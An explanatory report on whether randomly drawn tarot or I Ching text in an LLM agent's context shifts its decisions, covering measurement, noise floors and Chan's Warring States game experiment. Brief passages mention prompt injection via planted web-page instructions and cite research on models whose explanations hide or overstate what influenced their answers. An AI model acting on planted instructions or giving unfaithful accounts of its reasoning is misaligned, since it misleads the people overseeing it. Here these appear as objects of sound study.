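# How randomly drawn symbolic text in context shifts the decisions of LLM agents

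## What random symbolic text is and how agents come to read it

Random symbolic text is text that is chosen by chance, means something to its reader, and has no bearing on the reader's task. Examples include a tarot card, a hexagram from the I Ching (the ancient Chinese book of divination), a quotation pulled out of a hat, and a short story about somebody else's troubles. People have long consulted such texts before making decisions. Software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read them too. An agent reads a lot of text before each action, and that text can include a card. The agent may act differently after reading the card, even though nothing on it helps with the task. This is possible because of how an LLM produces its output.

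### From context to action

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The model produces answers, plans and commands to other programs this way. Its context is everything it reads before it answers: the operator's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the software has added.

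Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with a refund request in front of it. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers, $h$, and compares $h$ with a stored list $w_i$ for each candidate token, which gives that token a raw score $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$ (the last term is a fixed offset). Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

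$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ the agent looks up the order about 64% of the time and escalates about 20% of the time.

Random text can affect $h$ because attention lets the network mix information from every earlier position in the context into it. The network has no separate filter for irrelevant text, so it has to learn during training to give such text little weight, and it may learn this imperfectly. Suppose a stray sentence about asking others for help raised the score for escalation by half a point (an invented figure), from 1.35 to 1.85. The probability of escalation would rise from 20% to 29%. Looking up the order would still be by far the most likely action, so someone watching a single run would probably not notice the change.

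The $T$ in the formula is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters when the software picks a token. Low values concentrate the probability on the top-scoring option and high values spread it out. For the same four scores, the calculation by Hydari and Iqbal comes, in rounded percentages, to:

| Action | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
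| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The order of the options is the same in every column. Temperature can make an unlikely option more likely, but it can't change the ranking, and it has no content that could favour a particular option. A card in the context changes the scores before temperature is applied, so it can reorder the options, and it stays in the context for every token that follows. Even at temperature zero, an agent isn't fully repeatable. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, which can flip the choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

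Users can no longer set the temperature on some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude models, a request with a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. An error log that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction on an OpenAI model. Users who want more varied behaviour from such models mostly have to vary the input.

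An agent is an LLM that acts by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a game. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent's state at round $r$, $S_r$, as having five parts: the goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world. The software writes some of this state into the model's context. The model produces text, the software parses the text into an action, the outside world returns an observation, and all of this goes into the next state, $S_{r+1}$.

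The model retains nothing between calls. An agent's "memory" is text that the software saved earlier and puts back into the context. Small differences can therefore grow. If one changed token turns a command to look up an order into a command to escalate the case, the agent gets a different result, writes different notes, and may never return to the path it would have taken. A card read in the first round can influence the tenth through the notes and results it led to, even after the card itself has dropped out of the context.

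### A tarot spread and an I Ching cast

A tarot deck has 78 cards: 22 trumps, or Major Arcana, such as the Magician and the Wheel of Fortune, and 56 suit cards. The reader shuffles the deck and lays some cards out in a spread, a fixed layout in which each position stands for a question, such as past influence, present concern or future direction. The shuffle determines which card lands in each position and, in many readings, whether it is upside down. A three-card spread has 78 × 77 × 76 = 456,456 possible outcomes, not counting reversals. The reader then interprets the cards. By convention the Magician stands for resourcefulness and creativity, and the reader has to work out how that applies to a job offer or a divorce. Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed tarot practitioners who use AI to interpret their cards. They point out that shuffling deliberately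 removes any causal link between question and card, which makes the two statistically independent, though they acknowledge that some tarot belief systems don't treat the outcome as random.

The I Ching has 64 hexagrams, each a stack of six lines that are either solid or broken ($2^6 = 64$). In the usual coin method, the diviner builds the hexagram from the bottom up, tossing three coins for each line and counting heads as 3 and tails as 2. An odd total gives a solid line and an even total a broken one, so every hexagram is equally likely. A total of 6 or 9, which comes up one time in four, marks the line as changing. The diviner then switches each changing line from solid to broken, or broken to solid, to get a second hexagram, and studies that too. Here too, chance plays no further part once the figure is complete, and the reader turns to the short texts for the hexagram and its lines.

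Those texts often suggest a course of action. In the first hexagram, Qian, the lines stand for a dragon in various positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy of Change (Yijing)* interprets the "hidden dragon" at the bottom as one that should avoid aggressive action, and the "arrogant dragon" at the top as one that will regret its excessive confidence. An experimenter can look for these tendencies in an agent's moves, but much still depends on the reader. The twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi treated the oracles as provisional. In his view, a hexagram's promise that remorse will disappear holds only if the reader is already doing the right things.

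People already use LLMs to interpret divination. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about divination with DeepSeek from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Users asked mainly about romance, careers, exams and prize draws in video games. These users received a reading and decided what to do with it, whereas an agent that reads a card both interprets it and acts on it.

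### Three conditions

The description at the start is too loose to use in an experiment, so here a text counts as random symbolic text if it meets three conditions.

1. **Chance.** A random process selects the text from a fixed set, without regard to the task. The item it selects is the draw.
2. **Meaning.** A competent reader can interpret the text and could connect it with a decision.
3. **No information.** The text gives the reader no reason to think one available action better than another.

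The first condition covers only part of the third. Let $W$ be the facts that determine the best action and $D$ the draw. A fair shuffle guarantees that $P(W \mid D = d) = P(W)$ for every card $d$, so drawing the Magician is no evidence about whether a customer deserves a refund. But a text can also inform through what it states. If the deck were the shuffled pages of the company's refund policy, a randomly drawn page may still settle the case. Checking the third condition therefore requires examining the contents of the whole deck as well as the shuffle.

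Divination texts don't quite fit here, because "avoid aggressive action" is advice, and sometimes good advice. But it carries no weight as evidence, since the coins could just as easily have produced the fourth line, whose "wavering dragon" should take flight over the depths despite the danger. An agent that knows how the text was drawn has no reason to prefer one piece of advice to the other. A deck in which nearly every card urged patience would be different, because chance would barely affect the advice.

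Several other things that people put into prompts fall outside the definition because they lack the required meaning. A random number such as "4,817" gives an agent nothing to interpret, though it might still shift a numerical estimate. A sentence with its words shuffled is a less clear case, because words like "dragon" and "hidden" keep their associations in any order and only the advice is lost. This makes a scrambled card a good comparison for an intact one. A formatting change, such as numbering options instead of bulleting them, may well change a model's answers, but it conveys no advice, even when it is chosen by a coin flip.

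A persona is closer to the border. The line "be aggressive" in a system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of anything the user writes, has meaning, but it isn't random because the operator chose it. Even if the operator chose it by coin flip, it still wouldn't qualify, because it is an instruction and so carries information about what the operator wants. That information gives an agent a good reason to attack more often, while drawing the Chariot does not.

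Whether a proverb counts as random symbolic text depends on how it was chosen. If somebody adds "look before you leap" because the agent is about to delete a database, the proverb fails on chance and on information, since a person who knew the task picked it as advice. The same proverb passes if it is drawn blindly from a book that also contains "he who hesitates is lost". A malicious instruction planted on a web page also fails on chance, because the attacker wrote it to cause a particular action.

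An LLM asked to name a random tarot card generates the name as it does any other text, from probabilities that depend on the context. In a conversation about a failing project, the Tower (a card of sudden ruin) may well become more likely than the Sun. The result looks like a random draw but isn't one, and it can reflect the model's own assessment of the project while appearing to the model as an outside opinion.

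### How the text gets in

People supply some of this text deliberately. Experimenters write it into the prompt, as in the Warring States experiment, where game-playing agents received divination text. Developers have also published add-ons that supply it. Trail of Bits' *Let Fate Decide* deals tarot cards to coding agents, which write and edit software, and ClawKit lists *Divination*, an add-on that offers tarot, runes and the I Ching to agents on the OpenClaw platform. In the OpenClaw add-on, a script selects the card or hexagram with the operating system's random-number source, and the model only interprets it. If the script can't run, the agent must tell the user so rather than choose a card itself. ClawKit also says that separating the draw from the interpretation reduces the model's confirmation bias, but offers no evidence.

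The agent calls such an add-on as it would any other program, and the output enters its context just as a search result would, but the framing is different. Oracle text is random symbolic text that reaches the agent as advice to interpret, and it comes with a request such as "consult this before you plan". That request is an ordinary instruction, not a random draw, and it signals that the operator wants the agent to take the text into account. An agent that weighs its hexagram may therefore simply be following the instruction, with chance determining only which hexagram it weighs. A short story placed in the context without such a request is a different case, because nothing has asked the agent to use it.

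Other text enters an agent's context by accident. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents that seem to match a request and passes them to the model with it. Anthropic's *Glossary* cautions that the technique's effectiveness depends on the quality and relevance of the retrieved text. Search tools can also return irrelevant text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a record of an agent that looks up Front Row, an old Apple media program. The tool finds no exact match and offers similar titles, including "Front Row Seat to Earth", an album, and "Front Row Motorsports", a racing team. The agent picks the right entry at its next step, but the other titles remain in the history it reads. Memory can also bring a note saved for one job into an unrelated one. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieval, memory and live web pages among the reasons two runs of what looks like the same request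 can differ.

Most accidental text strictly fails the first condition, because it isn't drawn at random. A search engine, for example, ranks pages by similarity to the query. The agent's situation is much the same either way, since its context contains meaningful text that has no bearing on the task. But accidental text is much less useful to an experimenter. With a random draw, the experimenter knows the possible texts and their probabilities, and can redraw while keeping everything else fixed. Whatever caused a stray search result to appear, such as the wording of the query or an earlier mistake by the agent, may also have influenced what the agent did next.

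## What counts as a shift in a decision and how to measure it

A shift in a decision is a difference in how often an agent tends to take each action with one text in its context rather than another. One run can't show a shift because the agent's action is partly random, so an agent that holds its position after drawing a tarot card might have held it anyway. What the difference means depends on which texts the experimenter compares.

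### Presence, draw and following

The presence effect is the change in an agent's choices from having a random text in its context, averaged over the draws. The draw effect is the change from receiving one draw instead of another. A draw effect is called following when the agent does what the text recommends.

Let $S$ be the state (the agent's situation and everything in its context apart from the random text), $Z$ the draw and $A$ the action. In a state $s$, the presence effect is the total-variation distance between the agent's choices under a control text $c$, which lacks the symbolic content, and its choices averaged over the draws:

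$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \Big|\, P(a \mid s, c) - \sum_z P(z)\,P(a \mid s, z) \Big|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to make the two distributions match. Conditional mutual information measures the draw effect:

$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_z P(z) \sum_a P(a \mid s, z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid s, z)}{P(a \mid s)}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the average of $P(a \mid s, z)$ over the draws. The result is the average number of bits an observer who already knows the state learns about the action by seeing the card. When an agent ignores the draw, $P(a \mid s, z)$ equals $P(a \mid s)$ for every card, so every logarithm is zero and $I(A;Z \mid S) = 0$. Conditioning on the state matters because pooling states can hide an effect. A card that makes an agent hold when it is weak and attack when it is strong may leave its overall rates of holding and attacking unchanged.

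Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the same quantity in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) to study how much added text changes a model's answers to questions about people and places. They call this quantity the susceptibility score, and each text's contribution to it that text's persuasion score. They compare each text with the average over all the texts, not with a control, so their measure doesn't detect a presence effect.

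Suppose an agent can either hold or advance. Under the control text it holds 50% of the time. A "retreat" card raises this to 80%, an "advance" card lowers it to 40%, and the two cards are equally likely. Averaged over the cards the agent holds 60% of the time, so the presence effect is 10 points. For the draw effect, each card's choices go against that 60% average:

- "Retreat": $0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.132$
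- "Advance": $0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.117$

The mean is about 0.12 bits. The agent's choice has 0.97 bits of uncertainty in total, so the card accounts for roughly an eighth of it.

Other invented agents illustrate that one effect can occur without another. The last column of the table shows how often the agent does what its card recommends, counting a hold as obeying "retreat". An agent that ignored this deck would score 50%.

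| Agent | Holds: control | Holds: "retreat" | Holds: "advance" | Presence effect | Draw effect | Obeys the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10 points | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| Cautious around any card | 50% | 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0 | 50% |
| Shifts that cancel out | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| Does the opposite | 50% | 40% | 80% | 10 points | 0.12 bits | 30% |

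The third agent obeys the cards as often as the agent in the worked example does, but comparing only averages would show no effect. Mutual information would reveal the effect, but not whether the agent was obeying the cards or doing the opposite.

A measure of whether an agent follows a card must therefore track the direction of the shift. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a text moves a model's answers toward a chosen target. For a card, the target would be the recommended action. A simpler method is to count how often the agent's decision matches the card, as in the table, but the match rate expected by chance is 50% only because the deck is balanced. If 80% of the cards urged caution and an agent held 80% of the time regardless of the card, its decisions would match the cards 68% of the time.

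Measuring following also requires deciding what each card or hexagram recommends. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the report of the Warring States experiment, Chan (2026) sorted the 64 hexagrams into four themes (advance, retreat, wait and cooperate) and tested whether the theme predicted the kind of order the agent gave. A null result is evidence against following, but weaker evidence against a draw effect, since a hexagram might push the agent in a direction that the four themes don't capture.

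### The noise floor

The formulas use true probabilities, which an experimenter usually has to estimate. Du and colleagues could read the probabilities from the model because they treated the next token as the answer. An agent's action takes many tokens, often after long reasoning, so the practical way to estimate the probability of each action is to run the same prompt many times and count how often the agent takes it.

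Even with identical prompts, two batches of ten runs from an agent that holds half the time will differ by chance by 18 percentage points on average, which is more than the presence effect in the worked example. This variation between repeated runs of the same prompt is the noise floor, and a supposed effect of the cards has to exceed it.

Chan directly measured the floor, meaning how much an agent's orders differ between runs with the same text. In the Warring States game, seven LLM agents command rival states, and one of them, Han, receives oracle text before it gives its orders. In a side test, Chan took 40 board positions, removed all memories from the context, and queried Han eight times per position under each of three texts (a control, an I Ching reading and a tarot spread), for a total of 960 calls. Chan scored the difference between two sets of orders as one minus the share of distinct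 orders that appear in both. For example, if two runs each give two orders and share one, they have one of three distinct orders in common and differ by 0.67. Pairs of control runs differed by 0.294 on average, which is the floor. Runs with an I Ching reading differed from control runs by 0.329, and the gap of 0.035 was well within chance ($p = 0.60$).

The noise floor depends heavily on the task. NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises experiments in which LLMs repeated their decisions on identical scenarios much more consistently than people did. Long tasks are noisier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 real software issues ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs within a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of issues solved, and runs still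 varied at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks with a time limit and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others didn't.

Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature zero. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that providers update models without notice, and that some research software stores replies and reuses them when a prompt is repeated. Such a cache would make an agent look perfectly consistent.

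Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing configurations, but detecting a small effect takes far more. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an experiment needs nearly 400 runs per condition to distinguish a 60% hold rate from a 50% one. It needs a little over 20 runs per card to distinguish the two cards in the worked example (80% and 40%). An experiment can easily be large enough to detect a draw effect but much too small to detect the presence effect.

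Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. An estimate computed from raw counts can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance can only push the estimate up. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) warns that this leads to frequent false rejections of independence. If each of the 64 hexagrams comes up three times and the agent ignores them, choosing among four actions with equal probability, the raw estimate will average about 0.88 bits, seven times the real effect in the worked example. One remedy is a permutation test, which *fastMI* (2022) uses. The test shuffles the pairing of draws and actions many times, recomputes the estimate each time, and checks whether the estimate from the real pairing is unusually high. In an agent experiment, the pairings should be shuffled only within each state.

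Rerunning an identical prompt may still underestimate the noise floor, because a card also makes the prompt longer and adds headings and line breaks. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that require the model to call a program correctly. In ten reruns at temperature zero, only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the tasks ever changed between pass and fail. They then made harmless edits, such as collapsing spaces or putting labels around the request, and report a spread 11 to 58 times as large. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the rerun figure describes scores for all 150 tasks together and the figure for edits describes single tasks. Their correlations and accuracies allow a like-for-like comparison, in which two reruns disagreed on roughly 0.1%, 1% and 1.2% of tasks, and two edited versions on 2.7%, 1% and 3.4%.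 The edits therefore changed results more than rerunning did for two of the models and about as much for the third. Average accuracy hardly moved, since the edits mostly changed which tasks passed. A careful card experiment would use several control texts that mean the same thing and take the variation among them as its noise floor.

### What each comparison isolates

A card adds length, evocative words, a piece of advice, and usually a request to interpret it. Each comparison removes some of these elements.

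| Comparison | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Oracle text against no text | The whole package |
| Oracle text against a length-matched control | Words and advice, and the request too unless the control has an equivalent one |
| Intact text against scrambled text | Whether the words add up to advice |
| One fixed draw against another | Only which card the agent received |
| A fresh draw in each run against a control | Whether there is a card, averaged over the deck |

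Comparing an agent given a tarot reading with one given no added text shows how installing a tarot add-on changes the agent's decisions. It can't show that the tarot content caused the change, because any paragraph asking the agent to stop and reflect might have done the same.

Matching the length takes care. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with a short neutral phrase, then with that phrase repeated to match the original's word count. Comparing the two replacements shows the effect of length alone. Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, so *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) matches its substitutes token by token, using padding in one version and a repeated sentence in another. But both kinds of filler look odd, and a model may react to that.

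Control text meant to be neutral can also shift responses. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used a control with an invented name, defined by an unrelated rule about preferring options that come earlier in a list and have shorter names. It shifted responses by 0.80, although the experimenters had set 0.10 as the limit for "no effect". Chan's control has a similar weakness. It asks Han to identify the greatest threat to its survival, its likely attackers and allies, and the most important territory. This is tactical coaching, which could explain a difference between the control and the I Ching.

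Scrambling is meant to keep a text's words and length while destroying its advice. Chan's program split the text at spaces and shuffled the pieces. Classical Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese judgment stayed intact for many hexagrams, and Han's model can read it. Chan also deliberately kept each hexagram's English name, such as "Peace". The scrambled condition therefore still contained some coherent advice, though less than the intact one. Even perfectly scrambled text could alter an agent's play, because the agent may try to make sense of it.

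Testing one fixed card against a control mixes the presence effect with the draw effect. In the worked example, an experimenter who used only the "retreat" card would report that tarot makes agents hold 30 points more often, while one who used only the "advance" card would report a drop of 10 points. Drawing a new card for each run avoids this and gives the average for the deck, but the experimenter has to record which card came up. Without that record, an agent that holds 60% of the time under either card looks the same as one that holds 80% of the time under one and 40% under the other.

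### Games that share a memory

A statistical test requires the number of independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends counting them at the level where the experiment independently redraws its conditions. Counting at a lower level is called pseudoreplication.

When agents have memory, it is easy to treat games as independent when they are not. In a campaign, a series of games in which agents carry memories from one game to the next, the result of the first game affects the second. Suppose the cards have no effect and North and South are equally likely to win the first game. Afterwards every agent's notes record that the winner's approach works, and the same side wins the next nine games. An experimenter runs one ten-game campaign with cards and one without. Half the time, different sides win the two campaigns, each by ten games to none. Fisher's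 exact test, treating the 20 games as independent, then gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The test should give a false positive at most 5% of the time, but here it does so 50% of the time because the 20 games contain only two independent results, one per campaign.

Memory needn't be so decisive to cause trouble. A common formula gives the effective number of observations in a group of $m$ as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

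where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between groups. (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same statistic to measure how consistent agents are from one trial to the next.) If memory only tilts each campaign to 80:20 odds in favour of one side or the other, $\rho$ is 0.36 and ten games are worth about 2.4 independent ones.

Chan ran each condition of the Warring States experiment as a single campaign of ten or eleven games, and acknowledges that the differences between conditions may partly be ordinary differences between campaigns. Running more campaigns would address this, but with three per condition, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to assign the six campaigns to the two conditions. Four per condition lower the minimum to 0.03 but require 80 games. Wiping the memory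 after each game takes fewer games and makes them independent, but it also removes any effect that works through memory. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five independent groups as descriptive.

The same issue arises without memory when an experimenter wants to generalise. A thousand runs of one prompt in fresh contexts may well be independent draws from one model's behaviour on that prompt, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them as a thousand participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. For a claim about prompts in general, the unit of analysis is the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups its data by prompt for this reason, and notes that counting every row separately would have inflated one of its samples more than a hundredfold.

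### Choices that can produce a finding

Even with the right unit, an experimenter can find an effect by trying enough versions of the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that allow this: selecting the model, setting up its memory and tools, wording the prompt, designing the task, handling and analysing the responses, and deciding what to report. In a card experiment, the experimenter also decides whether to include reversed cards, how firmly to ask the agent to use the reading, whether to count an invalid order as a hold, and whether to measure the first move, the number of attacks or the winner of the game. If an agent ignores its cards, twenty independent tests still have a 64% chance of producing at least one result below the 5% threshold.

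A researcher can select for an effect without being dishonest or running any extra tests, for example by rewriting a prompt because the agent "didn't engage with the card" and stopping once it does. Reporting only the model that responded also selects for an effect. Vaccaro ran one anchoring experiment in 2,430 defensible versions, and the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than is typical in people. Results can also change as data come in. The p-value for one of Chan's tarot findings went from 0.007 to 0.091 and back to 0.006 as Chan added games and replaced others.

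The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the experimenter publishes the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. With Vaccaro's template, the experimenter provides the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for retries and refusals, and a history of the pilot tests. Lin recommends naming one or a few primary tests in advance, correcting for the number of tests, and labelling everything else exploratory.

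The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is pointless for experiments on LLMs, because a sceptic can rerun an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, since expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Published code doesn't help much either, because it shows the version that worked but not the ones the researcher abandoned.

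Cheap reruns are an excellent check on sampling luck, but they don't protect against a prompt selected because it showed an effect. If a card seemed to shift an agent's choices only because of a lucky batch of runs, a thousand more runs will reveal that. But if only one wording in fifteen makes a model sensitive to tarot, that wording will keep producing the effect however often anyone reruns it, and the general claim that tarot sways agents will still be wrong. Testing that claim requires varying the wording, the deck and the model, which costs more, and few reviewers will do it. Long campaigns with seven agents are expensive even to repeat unchanged, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time someone tries.

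Preregistering a single prompt also has a limit, because it is only one of many reasonable prompts. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of prompts and models, along with a rule for combining the results, and reporting all of them. In experiments with random text, the experimenter can also make all the draws in advance and publish them, with a table of what each card recommends, before any agent acts.

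## Whether an agent follows the oracle it is given

Chan's Warring States experiment is the only direct test of divination text on LLM agents, and it found no sign that the agent follows its oracle. The agent discussed its card or hexagram in most rounds, but the draw didn't predict what the agent did. It is harder to tell whether the readings changed its decisions in some other way, because the texts Chan compared differ in more than their symbolism.

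### The game and the four texts

Augustin Chan, an independent researcher, based the game on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then write orders for their armies. Seven states of ancient China share a map of 46 territories, 27 of which are supply centres. A state wins by controlling 14 supply centres within 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 plays all seven states, each as a separate agent. In every round, an agent reads a description of the board, messages from the other states and lessons saved from earlier games. It then orders each of its armies to hold, move to a neighbouring territory, or support another army.

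Only Han receives oracle text. Chan describes Han as the smallest and weakest state. It starts with two supply centres and two armies, while Chu, the largest, starts with four centres. Chan was interested in what the paper calls a "turtle" bias, the tendency of LLM players to sit still when they could expand. For example, Han's army in Zheng starts next to three unoccupied supply centres, and an order to hold leaves all three for other players to take.

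The conditions differ in the block of text that comes after the board:

- The control text asks Han to consider the greatest threat to its survival, which neighbours might attack or ally with it, and which territory matters most.
- The I Ching text gives Han a hexagram cast by the yarrow-stalk method, an older procedure than tossing coins that also makes all 64 hexagrams equally likely. In one round Han drew hexagram 6, Conflict. Its judgment advises the reader to stop halfway, seek counsel from someone of moral stature and avoid risks.
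- The tarot text lays out three cards, for the situation, a hidden influence and a recommended posture. Each card comes with a short meaning and a label. One spread had the Three of Swords reversed (recovery from betrayal, "retreat"), the Ace of Pentacles (a new opportunity, "hold") and the Four of Cups (contemplation, "observe").
- The scrambled text gives Han a hexagram with the English commentary jumbled. For hexagram 11, Peace, the commentary opens with "great The departs, arrives the small".

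The three oracle texts end with what Chan calls a mandate. Before giving any orders, Han must interpret the reading in light of the board, explicitly answer three questions about it, and base its orders on that interpretation.

### How Han played

| Text | Orders to hold | Reasoning length (characters) | Average peak supply centres | Games survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.3% | 309 | 2.45 | 4 of 11 |
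| I Ching | 53.7% | 449 | 2.30 | 5 of 10 |
| Tarot | 61.2% | 456 | 3.00 | 3 of 10 |
| Scrambled | 54.7% | 633 | 2.10 | 4 of 10 |

Han held more often with every oracle text than with the control, by 9 to 17 percentage points. It won no games in any of the four conditions, and the differences between its survival rates are too small to distinguish from chance.

The hold rates are weak evidence that oracles make an agent cautious. Chan ran only one campaign per condition, so the four campaigns in the table could have diverged for many reasons. Han also faced different positions across them. With tarot, Han held most often yet reached the largest territory, which is odd for a timid player. It makes more sense if an army took a free supply centre early and then stayed to guard it, since that army would have one move and many holds. A hold rate from complete games therefore reflects the situations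 an agent got into as well as its willingness to take risks.

The comparison between the I Ching and its scrambled version is more informative because both used the same mandate and layout. If coherent commentary had been making Han cautious, scrambling it should have reduced holding, but the two hold rates are only one point apart.

Different instructions partly explain the differences in reasoning length. Han is told to "consider" the questions in the control text but must answer explicitly under the mandate, so an obedient agent will write more under the mandate. That can't explain why scrambled text produced 41% more reasoning than intact I Ching text under the same mandate. Chan suggests that the agent was trying to reconcile a coherent hexagram name with nonsensical commentary, though the extra reasoning didn't improve its play.

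### Citing the draw without obeying it

Han's reasoning cited the draw 77% of the time with the I Ching and 82% of the time with tarot. The mandate required Han to discuss the reading, so these citations are little evidence that the draw influenced Han's decisions. Given that requirement, it is surprising that Han left the reading out about a fifth of the time.

To test whether Han followed the oracle, Chan compared what each draw recommended with what Han then ordered. For the I Ching, the recommendation was the hexagram's theme (advance, retreat, wait or cooperate). A chi-squared test for an association between themes and orders gave $p = 0.95$, meaning that if the two were unrelated, chance would produce an association at least this strong 95% of the time. For tarot, Chan used the posture labels and got $p = 0.69$.

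This is the best-designed comparison from the games themselves. Han stayed in one condition for a whole campaign but got a new draw every round. Each hexagram was independent of the memories and alliances Han had built up, so a lucky campaign couldn't easily create or hide a link between hexagrams and orders.

The test is still fairly small, since ten I Ching games of 20 rounds contain at most 200 draws. If half of those hexagrams recommended holding and half recommended moving, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 60% hold rate after one kind and 40% after the other. It would miss a gap between 55% and 45% about 70% of the time. The results are therefore evidence against the agent regularly following its hexagrams, but they don't rule out that it follows them occasionally.

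The I Ching test could also miss effects because of how it classifies the advice. Hexagram 6 advises seeking counsel, and a player who took this seriously might message a stronger neighbour and leave its armies where they were. The test covers only orders, so it would miss the message. It also pools all rounds, which can hide an effect that depends on Han's position.

A configuration error also affected six of the ten I Ching games, which gave Han only the hexagram's number and left the name, judgment and commentary blank. According to Chan, the agent accurately recalled the missing content from its training in every one of those games. So a bare number such as "Hexagram 6" can work as symbolic text for a model that can interpret it unaided. But what the agent recalled may have stressed something other than the theme Chan assigned.

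The tarot test avoids much of this because the prompt states each card's posture. A null result with such explicit labels is stronger evidence against following than the I Ching result. One weakness is that Chan classed 58% of the cards, or about 45 of 78, as leaning defensive. This means 93% of three-card spreads contain at least one defensive card, so an agent looking for a reason to hold could nearly always find one. The spreads therefore differ less in their practical advice than the variety of the cards suggests.

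An agent that often discusses a card but doesn't follow it may be choosing a sensible order from the board first and then interpreting the card to match. "Stop halfway" could justify either holding a mountain pass or capturing one territory and going no further. This would explain both the frequent citations and the missing correlation, but Chan's tests don't establish that it happened.

Research on models' explanations has mostly documented the reverse problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer and the model didn't mention it. In one, when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Han, by contrast, kept mentioning the draw even though it apparently made little difference. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) covers both errors by defining explanations as faithful when the causal effect of each concept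 on a model's answers matches how often the model's explanations imply such an effect. By that standard, Han's explanations overstated the role of the draw.

A closer reading of the transcripts might separate reasoning that depends on the oracle from reasoning that only mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three other models make this judgment about hints, and a hint that the model brings up in order to dismiss doesn't count. Applying this method to Han would probably lower the 77% and 82%. The results could still be wrong, because Han's mandate is to ground its orders in the interpretation, and the agent may write its reasoning to fit. Changing the card while keeping the position fixed would be a better check.

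### The same positions without memory

The tests of following measure the draw effect, so they can't rule out a presence effect, in which any hexagram changes how Han plays. Comparing complete games doesn't settle that either, because the games drift into different positions. Chan therefore kept the positions identical in the memory-free side test that supplied the noise floor. Chan ran Han eight times in each of 40 positions under the control, I Ching and tarot texts, leaving out the scrambled text, and compared Han's hold rates as well as its orders.

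Hold rates showed no reliable change ($p = 0.45$). Chan used a Friedman test, which ranks the three texts within each position and checks whether any consistently ranks higher. Chan tested every text on the same positions, so an army with nothing left to capture can't distort the comparison as it can in a complete game.

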